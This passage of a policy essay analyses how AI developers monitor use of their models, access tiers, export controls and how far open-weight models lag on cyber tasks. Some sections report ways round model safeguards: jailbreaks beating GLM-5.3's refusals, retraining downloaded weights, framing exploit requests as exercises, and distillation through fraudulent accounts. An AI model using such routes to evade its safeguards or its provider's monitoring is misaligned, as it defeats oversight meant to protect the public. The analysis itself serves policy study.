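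In the second review, Microsoft's investigators examined the company's own financial records, internal documents and messages without opening any of the customer's data. They found support for parts of the story in the amount of Azure storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and in its use of AI services. Microsoft had held much of this evidence all along but had no reason to connect a large storage bill with phone surveillance. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy promises to customers.

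Journalists thus discovered the use about three years after the system started, and Microsoft acted seven weeks later. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and sources said it planned to move them to Amazon. The withdrawal still hurt the unit somewhat and showed other customers that Microsoft would sometimes enforce its terms against a government.

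Providers can see who uses which service, how much, and where, even when they cannot view the content. A model developer could notice, for example, that a customer approved for translation has begun to process drone video around the clock. The volume would not prove a breach, but it would give the developer reason to ask the customer about the change.

### Systems the provider cannot read

In a classified deployment, a developer lacks most of the evidence Microsoft had. The contract limits what the customer may do, but the developer needs evidence of a violation to enforce it, and the customer holds that evidence.

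Anthropic's position with the Pentagon shows how little monitoring a developer may still be able to do. Anthropic can't see even the risk scores for Claude Gov's prompts, and a single question from an executive to a supplier about an operation made the Pentagon suspicious. If a developer can learn about drift only by asking, and its questions annoy the customer, it will probably ask less often.

Cleared staff, such as those OpenAI has in its Pentagon deployment, can help detect drift if they can see the relevant activity. If an army unit with approval to translate radio calls began to let a drone choose its own targets, a cleared engineer might notice the change and tell cleared colleagues. OpenAI could then end the contract, though it could not tell the public why. OpenAI's public account does not make clear whether its staff can read conversations or only the classifiers' results. An engineer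 who sees only a rising classifier score is in the same position as OpenAI is with a bank that uses Private Safety Processing.

Audit logs are probably plentiful, because US rules require agencies to monitor what users do on classified networks, mainly to catch leakers. Such a log could show that an officer asked a model at 4:10 to rank forty trucks and approved the list at 4:11, but not whether he thought about it in between.

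Logs are useful when someone independent of the users reads them. An example from outside AI is the FBI's searches of a foreign-intelligence database. A surveillance court's opinion, published in May 2023, described more than 278,000 improper searches, including some about protesters, crime victims and donors to a political campaign. Justice Department reviewers had found such searches by checking the FBI's records. The companies that supplied the communications could not have found them because they never saw the searches. The case suggests that inspection can detect misuse but can be slow, since the improper searches had gone on for years.

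An inspector general with the right clearance could sample users' conversations with an AI model and compare them with the contract. The Pentagon could also publish monthly totals of prompts by risk score, which would reveal a shift from translation to targeting without disclosing any messages. The public accounts of the Anthropic and OpenAI deployments describe neither arrangement.

A contract can also prevent a provider from restricting a customer whose use has drifted. In October 2025 the Guardian and its Israeli partners reported, based on leaked documents, that Israel's cloud contract with Google and Amazon forbids the companies from restricting the government's use of their services, even if that use breaks their normal terms. If that is accurate, the companies could detect drift through monitoring but could not respond by restricting service, as Microsoft did. When a customer has an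 open model's weights on its own machines, the developer can neither see how the model is used nor restrict that use.

### Stopping drift before it happens

How well a measure works depends on whether the user strays by mistake or on purpose.

| Measure | Careless tester or agent | Dishonest firm |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on which addresses the firm's tools can reach | Prevent drift, if they cover the connection in use | Have little effect, because the firm sets them |
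| A model trained to stay within a stated scope | Often prevents drift | Has little effect, because the firm can state a false scope |
| Patterns across sessions, with review by the provider | Detect drift | May detect it |
| Alerts that only the customer can investigate | Detect drift | Warn the firm |
| Signed promises, verified identities, access logs | Assign blame | Assign blame, if the evidence survives |

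The prospect of blame also deters some misuse. The Ohio tester has shown that he works for a named firm, so he could lose his job and his certificates, while a criminal with a temporary email address has nothing similar to lose. This is probably the main way vetting reduces drift after admission, and it works only if users believe that somebody will check what they do.

The most promising preventive measure is to ask users for proof that they control each new target, or for the owner's signed permission, before a model attacks it. Neither programme's published rules include this. Many services that scan websites for weaknesses first make the customer prove control of the site, for example by placing a code on it. The clinics could have supplied the proof or permission in minutes. The billing company would have received an unexpected request and learned about the password before anyone used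 it.

Such a check would slow down honest testers and would not stop a firm that asks only for the exploit and runs it elsewhere. It would also give the developer the names of all clients, which some testing firms have promised to keep secret. A cloud company or an industry body could hold the proofs instead and tell the developer only whether a target is cleared.

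## What tiers and export controls achieve, and what they cost

Vetting and monitoring cover only the models that a developer hosts. Sooner or later another company publishes the weights of a model that can do the same work, and anyone can then use it without being monitored. Developers therefore claim only that their tiers give defenders a capability some months before attackers get it, so that defenders can fix the worst flaws in the meantime. The benefit depends on how many months defenders get and what they do with them.

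### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight model was about three months behind closed models in general ability in late 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on a broad index and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

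The lag was longer in computer security. In October, Barry estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The table also includes an average from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an estimate by Mozilla reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and one by the firm Lyptus Research reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

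| Date in 2026 | Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| May | Epoch AI | General ability, averaged since January | 4 months |
| July | AISI | Short security tasks | 4 months |
| July | AISI | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| September | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of tasks in general | 4.4 months |
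| October | Barry | Security skills | 6 to 7 months |
| December | Raschka | General ability | 3 months |

The October and December figures describe different models. Barry's October figure is for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, because Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The figures also depend on the date of counting. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, though neither Kimi nor Fable 5.1 had changed.

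The measured lag of open models can double depending on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. A company can train its model towards a public test, even without meaning to. Open models also lag further behind on long tasks. AISI found that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short security problems, but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short problems.

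A lag in months is easier to interpret as a difference in ability. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every *D* months, and open models are *L* months behind, then

open models' task length ÷ closed models' task length = 2^(−*L*/*D*)

Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models lagged by the same 5.7 months, so they could manage tasks about half as long as the leading models could. With Mozilla's figures, a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, the ratio is about 57%. For a given lag, faster improvement gives defenders with the better model a larger advantage.

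The measure that matters for access tiers is the time between a restricted model and an open one that can do the same damage, and none of the measures above is quite that. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) said that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". If they are right, the head start lasted less than five months. Barry's estimate leaves some doubt, because a lag of six or seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with models from before Mythos Preview was announced.

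### What defenders did with the time

The software industry normally publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after someone finds it, or about 45 days after a patch appears, so that users have time to update. A three-month lead therefore covers roughly one round of finding and fixing flaws.

Companies with their own code and staff to repair it used the time well. Anthropic reported in May that about 50 partners in Project Glasswing had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. More effort may explain part of the increase. According to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises AI research, a June essay from Epoch AI called Mythos Preview a real leap in writing exploits but left open how much better it was at finding flaws, because spending on the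 search had also surged. Companies also used Opus 4.7, which is on general sale rather than restricted, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 suspected flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, some unchecked, to maintainers and knew of 629 that maintainers had fixed. The limit is the number of people who can check, report and repair flaws. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic in the spring to send reports more slowly. A longer head start would benefit maintainers only if they also got more help.

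Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 of them since early September. The ledger covers less than a fifth of the findings, which may be why its total is so far below 629. Garrity also found over 1,600 duplicates and thinks that the longer a report waits, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, reviewed 34 of the reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

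Garrity also counts 442 publicly catalogued flaws that he credits to Anthropic, two of which attackers are known to have exploited. The low number could mean that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, as Garrity thinks, or that defenders patched the flaws before attackers found them.

Fixing a flaw can also help attackers, because the published fix shows where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working attacks on all six Firefox releases they tried, each in under two days and for about $1,000 of computing. The whole project cost more than $100,000, and similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, which leaves several days for such an attack. A company that finds flaws with a restricted model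 but is slow to ship the fixes may lose much of its advantage.

### How the capability gets past the tiers

Downloadable models are the largest gap in these controls. Z.ai first ran a small access tier, giving selected security partners GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Two weeks later it published the weights for anyone to use under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen requests and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, Baptista and Chen reported. But anyone who downloads the model can run it without the screening and retrain it to accept those tasks. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Those researchers work for a competitor that favours restricted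 release, but AISI also met almost no resistance when it tested earlier open models.

But few people can run the largest open models themselves. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a setup of 64 or more AI chips for it. Most small-time criminals would have to rent the model from a hosting company, which could screen requests much as Anthropic does. Hosts don't seem to do much screening yet. Ament and colleagues presented their attacks as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, stopped them.

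A second leak is distillation, training one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, no more than a busy programmer might produce, so a limit on each account would have caught little. Some of the traffic came through services that resell access to Claude. Identity checks make such accounts more expensive, but Anthropic doesn't put ordinary customers through the checks it requires for Red Team Access.

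How much copying contributes is unclear. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought in July that Moonshot had clearly distilled Claude to some extent, but that this was nowhere near the whole explanation for Kimi K3, which was also the largest open model so far. Tiers give some protection, because a copier can collect only the answers the model gives. Fable's classifiers block exploit writing, so training on its answers should improve a copy's programming more than its ability to carry out attacks. A copier with an approved account could collect more, which is another reason for the caps on users and the short-lived keys.

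### Leaving hacking out of the training data

Moonshot tried a safeguard that doesn't depend on who the user is. It removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October 2026 in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%.

The change therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement, 9.5 points out of 57.5. The rest presumably came from general skill at programming and reasoning, which Moonshot couldn't remove without ruining the product. This suggests that it will be hard to publish a strong programming model that can't hack. Based on early test results, Ament and colleagues thought K3.1 Pro might even be better than GLM-5.3 at the kind of attack they had tried.

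The method still has an advantage over classifiers, since its effect remains in the weights after someone downloads them. But a downloader could fine-tune the model on the missing material, and Moonshot's scores don't show how much that would cost. The removal also lowers the model's score by 9.5 points for every user, whether a hospital's security team or a thief.

### Do the models help attackers?

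Restricting a model improves safety only if the model gives attackers real help. The best way to test this is a randomised trial, and the largest in a real laboratory found no clear effect. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices a set of laboratory tasks similar to the steps for making a virus. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks.

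The trial had so few successes that it could have detected only a very large effect. Its models also dated from mid-2025, so they were well over a year old by December 2026. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot of that time did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but it is poor evidence about Mythos 5.2. It also didn't include trained biologists, who might gain more because they already have the manual skills.

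The evidence from computer security is newer but less careful. Ament and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 when it was about two months old, and tried to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with little money. But they had no comparison group, and they needed skill and a large budget to prepare the experiment. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so success there may not carry over to a well-run company. Real attackers do use open models. Axios reported in August that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but nobody knows how far the attackers would have got without them.

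On this evidence, the case for tiers is stronger for hacking than for biology. In both fields, it rests more on what models can do in tests than on measured gains by people using them. Test results may be reason enough for caution with a virus, where one success could be catastrophic, but they are a weaker reason to block routine penetration tests.

### Who pays for the restrictions

Restricting access most directly hurts defenders without approval. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that advanced security tools should reach small teams and open-source developers instead of staying with a few companies that sell closed models. The argument suits Z.ai's business, but Anthropic's own figures support part of it, since open-source maintainers are the people who most lack time and staff. Maintainers can now apply for Defense Access, but in April only Anthropic's chosen partners had the model.

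Some security firms already plan for losing access to closed models. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini explain in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* that their company, Hacktron, tests substitutes because a closed model might come under export control, or its developer might weaken it for security work without telling anyone. The second possibility worried them more, because customers at least know when a model openly refuses. They ran eight models with the same software on an application whose maintainers had recently fixed 15 known flaws. The open-weight models found slightly fewer of the flaws than the best closed ones.

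Hacktron compares its product with one from XBOW, another security company, which had tested Mythos Preview by May. Early access to a better model can decide which of these competing companies finds more flaws for a client. The developer that grants access may also be a competitor, as Anthropic is with Claude Security. No published evidence shows that Anthropic or OpenAI has refused a firm access to protect its own product, but a refused firm couldn't easily find out, because it can't see how the developer judged the firm's rivals.

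Foreign customers face a different risk, that a government will cut them off without warning. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reported in June that the suspension had raised doubts about the reliability of American AI and given Chinese rivals an opportunity. A hospital in Oslo that had built its appointment system on Fable 5, for example, would have lost access to the model for 18 days over a dispute it had no part in. Neither the American nor the Chinese government could have switched off an open-weight model that the hospital had already downloaded.

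Customers were using more Chinese models by the summer. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models, seven of the ten most used in August were Chinese open-weight models. The June order does not explain all of this, and price is a simpler explanation. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 for each task it solved reliably, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. Cheap models also bring in little money even when they are heavily used. Closed models took 96% of OpenRouter's model revenue between May and September 2025, though that was before the order. No study has yet separated customers who left out of fear from those who left to save money.

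### Whether delay is enough

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) makes the case against restriction. Uren wrote it in June, two weeks after the order against Fable 5 and just after the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told organisations to prepare for faster and more capable attacks. He took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep these abilities from malicious users. An export control on American models can't restrict a Chinese model on a server in Moscow, and according to Anthropic, weaker models could already do what had alarmed officials about Fable.

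The usual reply is that slowing the spread is enough. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. The gap doesn't have to grow for this argument to hold. If open models always stay five months behind, defenders get five months to prepare with each new generation, and Mozilla's well-staffed team made 271 fixes in less time than that.

That assumes attackers would have done serious harm with the model in the meantime, which Nathan Lambert, a researcher who supports open models, doubted in early October. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible damage, so he argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. That was before what people in the field called "Black October", a rush of critical flaws in widely used software and more reports of hacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*,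 Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how companies maintain software. His point that an exploit is only one step in an attack still holds. But defenders had had months to patch before GLM-5.3 was released, so the lack of visible damage in the weeks afterward doesn't show what would have happened without the delay.

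Export controls could also lengthen the delay by limiting the chips that Chinese companies train and run their models on. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the most advanced chips and the vast amounts of data needed for a competitive frontier model (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). The lag figures can't confirm that chip limits lengthen the delay, because they don't show how far behind Chinese models would be with unlimited chips, but the mechanism is plausible. By contrast, a ban on foreigners using a finished American model doesn't slow a Chinese company's training unless the company was copying that model's answers.

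Such a ban can even work against the argument from delay. As soon as someone publishes a capable open model, attackers everywhere can use it, whatever the American rules are. Defenders in Oslo or São Paulo get a head start only if they can use the closed model before then, and in June and September 2026 most of them could not use Mythos at all.
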